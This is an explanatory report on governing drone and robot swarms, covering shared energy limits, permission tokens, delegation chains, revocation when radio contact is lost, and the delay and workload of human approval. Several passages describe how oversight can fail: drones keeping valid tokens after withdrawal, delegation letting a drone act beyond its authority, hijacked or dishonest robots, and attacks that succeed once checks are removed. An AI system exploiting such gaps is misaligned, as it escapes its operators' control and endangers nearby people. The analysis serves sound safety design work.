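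Agreement among neighbours needs neither a counter nor shares. Each drone keeps an estimate *x* of the swarm's average energy, starting with its own energy, and repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of the drones it can hear:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + ⅓ Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here, *i* is the drone and *j* runs over its neighbours. When the estimates have settled, each drone multiplies its own by twenty to get the total. If every drone could hear every other, they could add up the figures after one exchange of messages. But if the drones are in a line along the bridge and each hears only the one on either side, agreement takes longer. With ten exchanges a second, the most persistent disagreement, between the two ends, takes about 28 seconds to shrink by 90%. With forty drones, it takes nearly two minutes.

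Drones can change speed many times in 28 seconds. If those at one end of the chain are flying fast and those at the other end are parked, the parked ones will underestimate the total and calculate that there is energy to spare. They may then take off and push the group over the ceiling. If the chain breaks in the middle, each half will settle on its own average, and more messages within that half won't correct it.

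Robots can agree perfectly on a speed and still be unable to reach it. In *Multi-Robot Coordination Under Physical Limitations*, Tasooji and Khodadadi (2025) design an agreement method for robots that meet at a common point. They warn that a cap on wheel speed can seriously degrade control, so they include the robots' limits in the calculation. An energy ceiling would need similar treatment, since a drone that has agreed to slow down keeps its energy until it has braked.

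All these methods treat energy somewhat as if each drone controlled how much it has, but a gust can speed up a drone that has not requested more. To stay within 50 J in a gust that could add 2 m/s, a drone must fly no faster than about 5.1 m/s in calm air. Twenty drones at that speed carry only about 510 J in total, so nearly half of the ceiling is reserved as a safety margin.

For the bridge inspection, fixed shares with such a margin seem the sensible starting point, because they keep working when the radio fails. Lending would be worth the extra complexity if many drones were often idle. A central counter would still help the supervisor see how close the group is to its ceiling, even if the drones' safety did not depend on it.

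### What SINT offers for swarms

SINT Labs says that its software handles limits of this kind. The preprint on *SINT Protocol* lists an adapter for swarm coordination, and a comparison table in a later README attributes "swarm collective constraints" to a component called SwarmCoordinator, without specifying the constraints. In an earlier copy of *SINT Protocol*, the physical limits are all in individual tokens, and the swarm adapter has a one-line description.

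A useful coordinator for the bridge might cap the group's total energy, set a minimum distance and limit how many drones move at once. Limiting the number is simplest because the gateway only has to count drones. If at most ten may fly at once and each token limits its drone to 10 m/s, their total energy cannot exceed 1,000 J in calm air. Capping energy directly would require each drone's mass as well as its speed, but the token fields in the earlier README include a maximum speed and no mass. Enforcing a minimum distance would require up-to-date positions from drones that may have poor satellite reception under the bridge.

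The earlier README also lists a way to submit several requests in one batch. The gateway returns a separate status for each request, which suggests that it evaluates them one at a time. To enforce a limit on the total, it would have to evaluate them together, or at least subtract each approved request from the remaining allowance before evaluating the next.

Checking every command could also be too slow. Twenty drones that each receive 100 velocity commands a second would generate 2,000 requests a second. SINT's published benchmark puts a typical check at about 1 millisecond, so a single process handling requests one at a time could manage only about 1,000 a second. Running several processes in parallel would solve this for individual limits, since one drone's speed limit does not depend on another's. But to enforce a limit on a shared total, the processes would all have to read and update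 the same number, which would slow them down again. It would be easier to check whole flights and leave the individual velocity commands to an onboard system.

The evidence for the swarm component is thin. The adapter had nine software tests when the whole project had 815, and still had nine when the project reached 1,772. In an April 2026 copy of *SINT Protocol*, the repository had one star and three forks, which are rough signs of interest from other developers, but it was only four weeks old.

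SINT's comparison table marks Microsoft's toolkit as having no collective constraints. That may have been accurate in April, but Siddique's post of 14 May shows working code for such a constraint, and SINT's README still had the old mark after that date. Microsoft's version is for software agents and does not involve kinetic energy, so SINT Labs could still fairly claim to be working on a different problem. Neither company has published evidence that its collective limits work on a group of robots.

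### From one robot's rules to the group's behaviour

Checking a total requires knowing the actions to be added up, and a swarm's supervisor may not know what actions to expect. She wants to approve group behaviour, such as "inspect the whole bridge and keep away from the crew", but engineers write a program for each drone. No general method predicts the group's behaviour from the individual program, or finds an individual program that is sure to produce the behaviour she wants.

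Winfield and colleagues argue that swarms differ from other machines because they rely on emergence to do their job. In most engineering, behaviour that emerges unexpectedly from the parts is a fault to remove. Winfield and colleagues add that swarms are typically stochastic, meaning that chance affects what they do, so the same program can lead to different results on different days.

Test flights can miss a rare swarm behavior by chance. Suppose the drones complete 100 flights without once gathering over the footpath. If the flights are independent and conditions stay the same, the true rate of gathering could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At ten flights a day, that would mean a gathering every three or four days on average.

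Simple rules can also produce a group that looks better behaved than it is. In the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking, each robot turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, and the group moves as a flock although nothing in the rule refers to the group. *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jond, 2025) points out that neither this model nor the Cucker-Smale model, another standard one, includes collision avoidance. A supervisor watching a neat flock on her screen might not realize that nothing in the program keeps the robots apart.

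Jond proposes a model that avoids collisions. The robots' behaviour depends on their relative positions and speeds, how crowded they are, and two adjustable settings. An extension lets the group switch between swarming and flocking in response to its energy. A supervisor who approved only the program would not know which of these behaviours she had approved. Her approval would also have to cover the settings and any switch the drones could make as their batteries ran down.

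Garzón Ramos and Hauert describe early research on swarm design as a series of puzzles, in which people worked out the rules for each group behaviour by hand. In more recent methods, engineers specify a task, and an optimization program searches for control software for the individual robots that makes the whole group score well on it.

This saves effort, but the result depends on what the score includes. If the score rewards photographs of the bridge and doesn't account for the crew, the winning program might send the drones over the footpath because the view is better there. Most of these methods still treat the swarm as a closed system, Garzón Ramos and Hauert observe, with uncertainty coming mainly from the robots themselves, but a public footpath is much less controlled.

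A risk assessment can at least prompt people to think about the swarm as a whole. Winfield and colleagues base theirs on BS8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and apply it to the individual robots and to the whole swarm. Their wider governance framework also draws on a checklist by Hunt and Hauert, which has separate questions about whether individual robots could cause physical harm and whether the swarm's emergent behaviour could. Seven of the checklist's ten questions concern the whole swarm. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that their risk assessment is subjective and may miss risks. They also knew of no commercial swarm in operation when they wrote, so they had no accident record to compare it with.

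### Can engineers verify a swarm of limited size?

One reply is that the supervisor only needs to know how twenty particular drones running one program will behave at one bridge, not how every possible swarm would behave. Engineers can sometimes verify a design this limited.

Suppose each drone is always in one of ten states, such as charging, taking off or inspecting. Twenty drones then have 10²⁰ possible combinations, too many for a computer to go through. But if the drones are identical, only the number in each state matters. That leaves 10,015,005 combinations, which a computer can examine in full. It could show, for example, that the program never has more than ten drones in the air, provided that the ten states describe the drones correctly.

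That counters the claim that nobody can verify a swarm, but the number of combinations grows quickly as the model becomes more realistic. If the model also records which of twenty sections of the bridge each drone is in, there are about 10²⁸ combinations even for identical drones. More efficient methods can avoid checking every one, but they depend on structure that the problem may not have. Giving each drone its own token can also undo the reduction. If every drone has permission for a different area, the drones are no longer interchangeable, and the computer has to keep track of which is which.

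Another approach is to build complicated behaviour by combining simple behaviours that engineers have already verified. *Unifying Control Architecture for Reactive Particle Swarms* provides a library of these base behaviours. It controls identical robots moving on a flat surface by adding together weighted base behaviours and outside commands, and reports trials in simulation and on real hardware.

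But combining base behaviours can cause the same problem as combining permissions. Suppose one behaviour moves a drone away from a neighbour at 3 m/s and another moves it towards a target at 5 m/s. If the neighbour is between the drone and the target, adding the two with equal weight sends the drone towards its neighbour at 2 m/s, even though each behaviour works when it runs alone. Somebody would have to verify the combination too, including the weights and any outside commands the supervisor might send.

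Verification also needs a precise statement of what the swarm must not do. The outdoor trials in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* dealt with collisions, which are easy to define. A proof that the drones never encircle anyone would rule out only the formations that meet the engineer's definition of encirclement.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon University and the National University of Singapore are now attempting this for much larger groups. Their three-year project, announced in *A New Swarm AI Project Takes on Safety at Scale* (Pappas, 2026), aims to develop algorithms with provable safety guarantees for tens, hundreds or thousands of robots. One of their questions is how to coordinate 300 robots against 1,000 opponents. The announcement describes palm-sized drones and a simulated flight through obstacles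 but reports no results. It also does not explain what the guarantees would cover beyond preventing collisions and decisions that could harm people.

A successful proof for the bridge drones would support a single permission, instead of twenty separate tokens, for one program with fixed settings to run at one site on up to a stated number of drones. If the proof covered twenty drones, the supervisor could not launch a twenty-first under the same permission. HDP-P already ties a token to a fingerprint of the AI model, which covers part of what this permission would need to specify, but its draft has no field for how many robots are working together.

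## Who can grant, pass on and withdraw authority inside a swarm?

An HDP-P token can list other robots as "permitted sub-agents" to which its holder may pass authority. This works well for two robot arms in the same factory cell, but robots in a swarm fail, trade jobs and lose radio contact, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

### Which machine holds the permission?

Helixar Labs ties every token to the hardware identity of one machine, so that nobody can copy it from one drone to another. Swarm designers, by contrast, want robots to be largely interchangeable. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) describes groups of hundreds or even thousands of robots that can potentially keep working when some of them fail, which is easiest if any robot can take another's place.

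If each of the twenty bridge drones may hand work to any of the others, the supervisor has to sign twenty tokens with nineteen names each, or 380 entries in all. A swarm of a thousand would need 999,000 entries. If drone 7 crashes and a spare takes over, she has to sign a token for the spare and replace the other nineteen tokens, because nobody can add a name to a token after she signs it.

A shorter list is easier to maintain but makes the swarm depend on a few machines. Helixar Labs describe a hypothetical search-and-rescue swarm in which only two named sub-agents may receive delegated authority. An attacker takes over a different node and orders the neighbouring drones away from the search area, but they reject the order because that node is not on the list. They would also reject orders from a legitimate replacement if both named machines failed, and they would follow orders from an attacker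 who took over either one. It is unclear whether the company's software checks the list, because the five checks Helixar Labs name in the package description cover the signature, irreversibility, forbidden zones, force and speed, but not sub-agents.

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose tying a robot's identity to a signed contract instead of a machine. The contract sets out the robot's purpose, its authority and the bodies it may occupy, and a hash of the contract identifies the robot. The AI model can keep learning without changing that hash, whereas HDP-P's fingerprint of the model's weights would no longer match after the first update. Moving to a new body requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash, which goes on a public record. The supervisor could let the spare take over drone 7's contract with one signature. But a list that named drone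 7 by its old hash would not cover the spare, so the other nineteen drones would need either new lists or a way to look up the change in the public record. The robot stays within its contract only if software correctly identifies the effect of each action, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is unsolved for open-ended actions.

As with the energy shares, replacing drone 7 is risky if it has lost radio contact but is still flying, since both drones would then have its authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in software. If an agent with a budget of 100 units creates two successors and each gets a copy of its permission, together they can spend 200. In the paper's proposed protocol, a central ledger divides the unspent budget between the successors and retires the old agent in the same step. The old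 agent can no longer act, because all its actions have to pass a checkpoint that consults the ledger. But drone 7 carries its own token and motors, so a ledger on the ground cannot stop it while the radio is down.

### How does authority pass from one robot to the next?

Suppose the supervisor lets drone 1 inspect both towers until noon and delegate parts of the work. Drone 1 gives drone 2 the north tower until 11:30, and drone 2 gives drone 3 the top half of that tower until 11:00. Each grant is narrower than the one before, as attenuation requires.

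*AgentCap* turns the rule into arithmetic. When an agent derives a new token from its own, the action and the resource must stay the same, and

b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

Here, *b* is the number of calls the token allows, *e* is its expiry time and *d* is how many more times the authority may be passed on. The primes mark the new token's values. Because *d* has to fall each time the authority is passed on, every chain of tokens eventually ends.

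In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents, the delegation chain itself contains the evidence that authority narrowed at each step. A person or system signs the first entry, which sets the scope, budget, expiry and maximum depth. Each agent that passes on the authority adds an entry naming the recipient and purpose, and signs it with its own key. If any entry has a wider scope than the one before it, the chain fails verification. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, the basic version of HDP records where a person's authority came from and where it went, but does not extend this narrowing rule across a supply chain of agents.

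Depth limits are awkward for a swarm whose members can communicate only with their neighbours. SINT reportedly allows three hops. If the drones are in a line along the bridge, authority from drone 1 gets no further than drone 4, and authority from drone 10 reaches only drones 7 to 13. The sample token for HDP-P's factory arm sets the depth to zero, so the arm may not pass on its authority.

A depth limit also does little to restrict the number of recipients. If each robot passes its authority to three others, 39 more robots hold it after three hops. Since attenuation doesn't total the budgets across tokens, each of the 39 could have the full budget.

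### Asking is not the same as commanding

In the designs above, the last drone in the chain acts under authority that it received from the first. In their paper on federated robots, Qin and colleagues take a different view. A robot that asks another for help does not hand over any of its own authority, and the second robot does the work under its own rules. They divide authority into four kinds:

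| Authority | What it settles | If drone 1 asks drone 2 to photograph a cable |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Whether a robot may ask | Drone 1 may ask for photographs but not for a landing |
| Execution | Whether the other robot may do it, given its own rules and condition | Drone 2 refuses if its battery is low |
| Override | Whether the request can displace other work | Never, by moving up the queue, by interrupting at once, or only in an emergency |
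| Audit | Whether the request and the action must go on record | Both appear in the supervisor's log |

Under these rules, if A may make requests of B, and B may make requests of C, it does not follow that A may make requests of C. Suppose the supervisor lets drone 2 ask drone 3 to move aside when they get in each other's way, because drone 2 can see drone 3 and judge whether there is room. Drone 1, at the other end of the bridge, can't see either of them, so it can't make that judgment even if it may make requests of drone 2.

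But drone 1 can still influence drone 3 indirectly. If it keeps requesting photographs from drone 2 that require drone 3 to move, drone 3 may end up over the footpath, although drone 1 could not have sent it there directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Checking each link separately, as Qin and colleagues require, would not catch this, because both requests are allowed. Drone 3 would need a record of who started the chain and why. A signed history like the one in *AIP* could provide this, but the drones would also need a rule for requests that begin with drone 1.

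### Can anyone measure how far a chain has drifted?

Tokens contain exact limits, but people often give permission in ordinary language. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives the example of a resident who tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy." The robot assigns the kitchen to a second robot, which tells a third to throw away food past its date. Each robot's interpretation may be reasonable, but the resident never agreed to lose any food. Haklidir is concerned with consent, which comes from the people the robots affect, not only from the robots' owner.

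He proposes a measure of how far the permission has drifted after *n* delegations:

Scope creep = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

S₀ is the set of actions the person originally agreed to, each with a place and a time. Cₙ is the set of actions the last robot treats as permitted. The fraction is the share of Cₙ that is also in S₀.

Suppose the maintenance crew's foreman agrees to four actions between 9:00 and 10:00: photographing the north tower, the south tower and the deck, and landing on the deck. Drone 1 passes part of the job to drone 2, which treats four actions as permitted: photographing the north tower, the deck and the footpath, and landing on the deck. The foreman didn't agree to photographing the footpath, so the scope creep is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Drone 2 then passes work to drone 3, which treats four actions as permitted: photographing the deck and the footpath, and landing on each. The foreman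 didn't agree to either footpath action, so the scope creep rises to 0.5.

Haklidir's measure would always be zero under strict attenuation, because each set of actions would lie inside the one before. His definition requires the first delegated consent to be a subset of the original. The measure can therefore detect only a failure of attenuation, and a gateway that had both lists could refuse the extra actions. The measure would be more useful for comparing what a robot plans to do with what a person said.

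The measure also treats all actions as equally serious. If drone 3 had a hundred permitted actions and only landing on the footpath was outside the foreman's consent, the scope creep would be just 0.01.

Haklidir's second score takes seriousness into account. It combines how irreversible an action is, how long ago the person consented, how many delegations have taken place and how ambiguous the original words were, with each rated from 0 to 1. In his example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance", and three hours later, the third robot in the chain is about to give the patient medication. Haklidir gives irreversibility a weight of 0.4 and the other three factors 0.2 each. He rates the medication at 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for the time since consent, 0.6 for the number of delegations and 0.3 for ambiguity, so the score is

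0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.375 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.495

This is above his threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215 and can go ahead.

The result depends heavily on numbers that someone has to choose. If a designer rated the medication's irreversibility at 0.45 instead of 0.6, the score would fall to 0.435 and the robot would give the medication without asking. Both ratings are in Haklidir's middle category, "partially reversible". He acknowledges that the weights and threshold need empirical work, and his paper reports no experiment. His rule for clearly irreversible actions is more dependable because the robot must ask a person directly, whatever the score.

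### Countersigned changes of role

Robots in a mixed swarm may need new roles during a mission because batteries run down and loads change. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, treat a new role as a change of permission. If the new role allows strictly fewer actions, the robot can switch once enough other robots confirm this. If it allows more, the operator must countersign, but can approve some increases in advance, up to a limit. Some roles, such as delivering medication in a hospital, always need a new decision from the operator, as does any change the operator has not provided for.

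The protocol measures every increase from a baseline that only the operator can reset. Suppose a drone's baseline role is to carry nothing and the limit is an extra 1 kg. If the protocol measured from the drone's current role, the drone could add 1 kg, then another, and so on. Measuring from the baseline prevents this, and also prevents a drone from switching to a lesser role first to make a later increase look harmless.

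Qin and colleagues tested the protocol with simulated fleets of 10, 50 and 100 robots in hospital, factory and defence patrol scenarios. The tests used real digital signatures but a modelled radio network. Switching to a lesser role took a median of 6.0 milliseconds with 10 robots, 11.3 with 50 and 17.7 with 100. Without the governance checks, it took 2.1, 3.4 and 4.8 milliseconds.

For roles with more permissions, advance approval covered 70–72% of requests. The remaining requests needed a live signature. The simulation assumed a median delay of 85 milliseconds for these signatures, which is enough time for a workstation to sign a request but too little for a person to read it.

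The researchers also tried four kinds of attack, 7,500 times each. None succeeded, which they say was expected because the rules exclude these attacks by design. In a more informative comparison, they kept the check on the operator's signature but removed the limit and the check on the stated reason for the change. Three of the four attacks then succeeded every time. Every step had a genuine signature, but together the steps went beyond what the operator intended.

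The protocol assumes that fewer than a third of the robots are dishonest. In a swarm of twenty, it tolerates up to six dishonest robots, and a switch to a lesser role needs fourteen confirmations. If seven robots lose contact, the remaining thirteen cannot approve even a reduction in permissions. A robot could still do less than its role allows, but it would keep permissions it should have lost. Qin and colleagues suggest switching to a known-safe role when the operator is out of reach, but under their rules that switch also needs fourteen confirmations.

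The membership is also fixed, and the protocol includes no procedure for adding a spare drone or for revocation. An attacker can still get an old signed record accepted by resending it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol also can't stop a hijacked robot from moving its own motors.

### Swarms that vote on their members

Robots at one site may belong to several owners, with no single operator to countersign. Zakir and colleagues let the robots govern their own membership through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Its rules run as a program on a blockchain, a tamper-evident record that the robots maintain together. The robots vote on who must leave, but newcomers enter by a fixed rule, for example two for every robot removed, and can't vote until they have contributed a set number of valid measurements.

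A vote begins when at least half the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, ask for one. Each eligible robot then submits a list of suspects. The program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it.

In the experiments, the robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and tried to agree on how much of it was white. The correct answer was 25%. Some dishonest robots always reported 0%. Others reported slightly less than the group's average, to pull the estimate down without standing out. Both kinds voted to remove honest robots. Zakir and colleagues compared a rule that newcomers could vote after one measurement with a rule that they had to make ten, and ran each simulation ten times:

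| Swarm at the start | Newcomers | Vote after ten measurements | Vote after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 robots, 4 of them dishonest | Three per removal, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest | Fewer honest robots removed by mistake | More honest robots removed by mistake |
| 12 honest robots | All dishonest: two per removal, and others at set times | Dishonest share reached up to 80%, then fell below 33% | Dishonest share reached up to 100% and stayed high |
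| 12 honest robots | Two per removal, and others at set times, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest | Subtle liars almost eliminated, but some honest robots removed | More liars remained |

A longer wait before voting clearly helps. But in the second experiment, the recovery to below 33% came in the last 15 minutes, when no new dishonest robots were arriving. Only the original robots could add entries to the blockchain, so when newcomers voted them out, the blockchain could stall, which would also stop further removals.

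Zakir and colleagues repeated the second experiment with real robots, starting with eight and allowing up to 24. They ran each combination of voting rule and type of liar once. The numbers fell much as they had in the simulations, but single runs cannot show how often the method would fail.

Unlike the countersigning protocol, the voting scheme can survive a dishonest majority, as long as the honest robots remove the dishonest ones before those robots gain the vote. But the voting period lasts five blocks, or 75 seconds at the target rate of one block every 15 seconds. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 750 m in that time. This delay may be acceptable for a robot that reports false measurements but not for one that is flying at people. A vote to exclude a drone makes the other robots ignore its data but does not make the drone land.

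The bridge drones act under the supervisor's authority and cannot create more of it by voting. Their vote could bind her only if she had agreed beforehand to accept the result. Zakir and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for future swarms, in which people set the rules for removal and keep the right to pause or reject decisions, while the robots handle routine votes. Their experiments did not include people in this role. Countersigning is simpler if one company inspects the bridge. Voting makes more sense if two companies share the bridge and neither accepts the other's supervisor.

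### Withdrawing authority from a drone that is out of contact

Suppose the supervisor sees the maintenance crew walk onto the footpath and withdraws the drones' permission to fly above it. One drone has just lost its radio link, and its token is valid for ten more seconds. At 10 m/s, it can fly another 100 m before the token expires.

With one-second tokens, it could fly no more than 10 m. But the twenty drones would then need twenty renewals a second, and a brief radio fade would leave a drone without permission to continue. More generally, if *v* is the speed, *T* the token's lifetime and *N* the number of drones, then

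distance flown after withdrawal ≤ vT  
renewals per second = N/T

Multiplying the two gives *vN*, which is 200 for this swarm whatever the lifetime. Halving the distance therefore doubles the number of renewals.

Lost messages make the problems with short lifetimes worse. If 1% of renewals fail at random and each drone tries once a second, some drone will have to stop about every five seconds. If each drone tries three times a second and stops only after three failures in a row, this happens about once every four and a half hours, but this takes 60 renewals a second. Real fades, however, tend to cause consecutive failures, because a bridge pier that blocks one message will probably block the next two as well.

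The supervisor can avoid most of the radio traffic by sending a heartbeat, a regular signal, and having the drones' permissions lapse if they stop receiving it. One signed broadcast a second could serve all twenty drones and list any whose permission she had withdrawn. Each broadcast would need a serial number or timestamp so that the drones could reject an old one replayed by an attacker.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a framework for software agents that could express such a rule. It treats a delegation as a contract whose conditions the software checks whenever the agent makes a request. One of the paper's examples is "expires in 10 seconds". A condition requiring a heartbeat within the last second would work the same way, but anyone who jammed the radio could then stop the whole swarm.

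Neither heartbeats nor short tokens can provide both immediate revocation and uninterrupted work when the network splits. A drone that receives no signal can't determine whether the supervisor has withdrawn its permission or a pier is blocking the signal. If it keeps working through two seconds of silence, it will also keep working for two seconds after a withdrawal that failed to reach it. Making it stop at the first missed signal would shorten that delay, but it would then stop whenever a pier blocked the signal. The CAP theorem describes a similar limit for databases. When a network splits, the separated parts cannot all keep answering requests and still be sure of staying consistent with one another.

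Passing the withdrawal from drone to drone would help only if some route to the missing drone remained and every drone along it passed the message on. At ten exchanges a second, the message could travel along the line of twenty drones in about two seconds.

Existing designs differ in what they allow when contact is lost. In *HDP*, a robot can check a token offline, so it can keep working in a tunnel but would miss a later withdrawal. Zhu and Wang's system for software agents refuses actions during a network split until it has current evidence of authority. In the role-change protocol from Qin and colleagues, robots that can't reach the operator can still use increases in authority that the operator approved in advance, but requests for a live signature have to wait.

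HDP-P requires a check for revocation immediately before each irreversible action and periodic checks for other actions, though Helixar Labs have not settled how often. Flying to another part of the bridge appears to count as reversible, so a drone heading for the footpath would get only the periodic checks.

A chain of delegation makes withdrawal harder still. Under the rule in *AgentCap*, no token can outlast its parent, so when drone 1's authority expires, everything derived from it expires too. Revocation doesn't spread automatically. If the supervisor withdraws drone 1's authority while drone 3 is out of contact, drone 3 still holds an unexpired token with a valid signature. Zhu and Wang's checkpoint would reject that token only if drone 3's next request had to go through the checkpoint.

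The supervisor can give different permissions different lifetimes. Permission to fly above the footpath could lapse after one second without a heartbeat, permission to photograph a tower after ten, and permission to fly home only when the battery runs out. A drone that lost contact above the footpath would have to leave almost at once, but it would still have permission to go home. She could not quickly withdraw that permission from a drone out of contact, so she would need to be sure the route home was safe before granting it.

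## How far does human approval lag behind robot control, and what happens when it is required anyway?

Even with a perfect radio link, a supervisor takes time to answer a request, while the drone needs a new velocity command every hundredth of a second.

### Reacting and understanding

People respond fastest to a signal they expect. Most need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. If there are several lights, each with its own button, they often need around half a second, and adding more lights and buttons slows them further. In both cases, they already know what each light means.

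A driver who takes over from an automated car also has to find out what is happening on the road, which usually takes several seconds, and longer if they were busy with something else. Approving an unfamiliar request is more like taking over a car than pressing a button. If a drone asks to leave its permitted area and pass under the deck, the supervisor has to find it on her screen, look for cables and people, and judge where the neighbouring drones are heading. If she presses "yes" after half a second, she has seen the request but probably hasn't understood it.

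Companies that run driverless vehicles employ human agents to answer questions the vehicles send. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says that the average answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the agent's review and the network delay. The typical one-way network delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

| Event | Approximate time | Distance at 10 m/s |
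|---|---|---|
| One cycle of a fast motor loop | 1 ms | 1 cm |
| Interval between the drone's velocity commands | 10 ms | 10 cm |
| One planning step, according to Helixar Labs | 10–100 ms | 10 cm–1 m |
| One new action from a vision-language-action model | 5–200 ms, depending on the model | 5 cm–2 m |
| Network delay to a US agent and back, at Waymo | 300 ms | 3 m |
| Pressing a button when an expected light comes on | 250 ms | 2.5 m |
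| Choosing between several buttons | 500 ms | 5 m |
| Taking over an automated car, or judging a request | Several seconds | Tens of metres |

A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 50 m while it waits five seconds for a human's answer. Suppose it can see 20 m ahead, brakes at 5 m/s² and keeps flying while it waits. To stop within those 20 m if the answer is no, it would have to slow to 3.7 m/s or less. If the answer takes 12 seconds, the limit is about 1.6 m/s, which is walking pace.

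The delay matters less when the drone can request approval early. It may be able to predict a minute in advance that it will need to enter the next section of the bridge, but a gust can hit without that much notice. The supervisor may also need time to check that the drone's information is correct. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, warns that these checks can take seconds or minutes, which may be too long in a fast-changing operation.

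### What SINT's benchmark leaves out

The *SINT Protocol* preprint reports that the gateway adds no more than 5.1 milliseconds in 99 out of 100 checks. This fits within the 10 milliseconds between commands in a loop that runs 100 times a second, which SINT Labs uses for comparison. But since SINT puts velocity commands in the act tier, a command could pass the software check in time and then wait several seconds for a person to approve it.

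The benchmark times only the software. An April 2026 copy of *SINT Protocol* reports the same latency, about 3 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, for all four approval tiers, so the measurement must end before a person answers a request in the top two tiers.

If people had to approve every velocity command and took five seconds over each, one drone would need 500 approvers working in parallel and the swarm would need 10,000. Each command would still arrive five seconds late. Some AI models generate movements in short runs, which would reduce the number of decisions, but with one approval for every half-second run, the swarm would still need forty decisions a second.

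The software figure also comes from a small test. SINT Labs ran 600 checks in a single process on an Apple M3 Pro laptop chip and kept the data in memory. One drone would generate that many checks in six seconds. Checks could take longer on a slower drone computer, or if the gateway had to write its log to a database. Even at the reported speed, about one command a second on each drone would take more than 5.1 milliseconds to check, and the preprint's abstract gives no maximum.

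HDP-P avoids part of this problem by staying out of the motor loop, which Helixar Labs say runs at 1,000 cycles a second or more. But when a person has to confirm an action, a five-second answer lasts as long as fifty 100-millisecond planning steps. A robot arm about to cut a sheet of metal can usually stay still for that long, but a drone that needs to dodge a cable can't.

### One supervisor and one queue

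Suppose the drones ask for approval only for important actions. Each drone sends a request every five minutes on average, and the supervisor answers each one in 12 seconds on average. Twenty drones then send four requests a minute and she can answer five, so she is busy 80% of the time.

That sounds manageable, but the average request takes a full minute. The standard formula for a queue with a single server is

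W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here, λ is the number of requests that arrive per minute, μ is the number the supervisor can answer per minute, and W is the average time in minutes from request to answer. With λ = 4 and μ = 5, W is one minute. On average, a request waits behind earlier ones for 48 seconds, and answering it takes the other 12. Requests arrive at random, so she sometimes has none and sometimes has several at once. She can't use the quiet periods to get ahead.

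| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20 seconds |
| 15 | 60% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 80% | 60 seconds |
| 24 | 96% | 300 seconds |
| 25 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 20 to 24 drones increases the number of requests by only 20% but makes the average answer take five times as long.

The wait for approval also varies widely between requests. With twenty drones, about one request in twenty takes more than three minutes, and only 8% are answered within five seconds. A smaller swarm would shorten the wait but not eliminate it, because even a lone drone waits 12 seconds on average.

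This formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that answer times vary widely around their average, and that drones keep making requests at the same rate while earlier requests are waiting. The last assumption is often wrong, because a drone that hovers until it gets an answer may have nothing else to ask. If each drone makes its next request an average of five minutes after its last answer, the average wait is about 33 seconds with twenty drones and about 50 seconds with twenty-five. The queue then can't grow without limit, but three or four of the twenty-five drones are waiting at any given time.

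A second supervisor would help. Under the original assumptions, two supervisors who share forty drones and a single queue answer in about 33 seconds on average, compared with 60 if each handles twenty separately. Sharing is faster because neither supervisor sits idle while the other has a backlog. But each has to know enough about all forty drones to judge any request.

The supervisor could also answer urgent requests first. If one request in ten is urgent and she finishes what she is doing before turning to it, urgent requests take about 22 seconds and the others about 64. That might help a drone with a low battery, but it is much too slow for one in a gust. The drone's software would also have to decide which requests were urgent, and a hijacked drone could mark all its requests as urgent.

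### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. A common formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention, and the interaction time is how long the person spends on it each time. For the bridge drones, the formula gives 300/12 + 1 = 26. But it assumes that each drone needs attention exactly when the supervisor has finished with the previous one. If 26 drones make requests at random times and wait for each answer before continuing, they wait about 55 seconds on average. Whether 26 drones is acceptable depends on whether they can safely wait that long.

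According to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), the limit varies from swarm to swarm, depending on the task, how people give instructions and how the swarm behaves.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested much larger numbers of robots in its OFFSET programme. In the final exercise in November 2021, two commanders mostly took turns directing a mixed swarm of flying and ground robots at an urban training site. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They estimated the commanders' workload mainly from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates indicated overload.

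The commanders, however, chose group tactics, such as surveying a building, rather than approving individual movements, and the software could select the vehicles. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback choosing a play. When one commander issued fourteen tactics in about a minute, Adams and colleagues called this "a very high number". The controller of a single bridge drone issues 6,000 velocity commands in that time.

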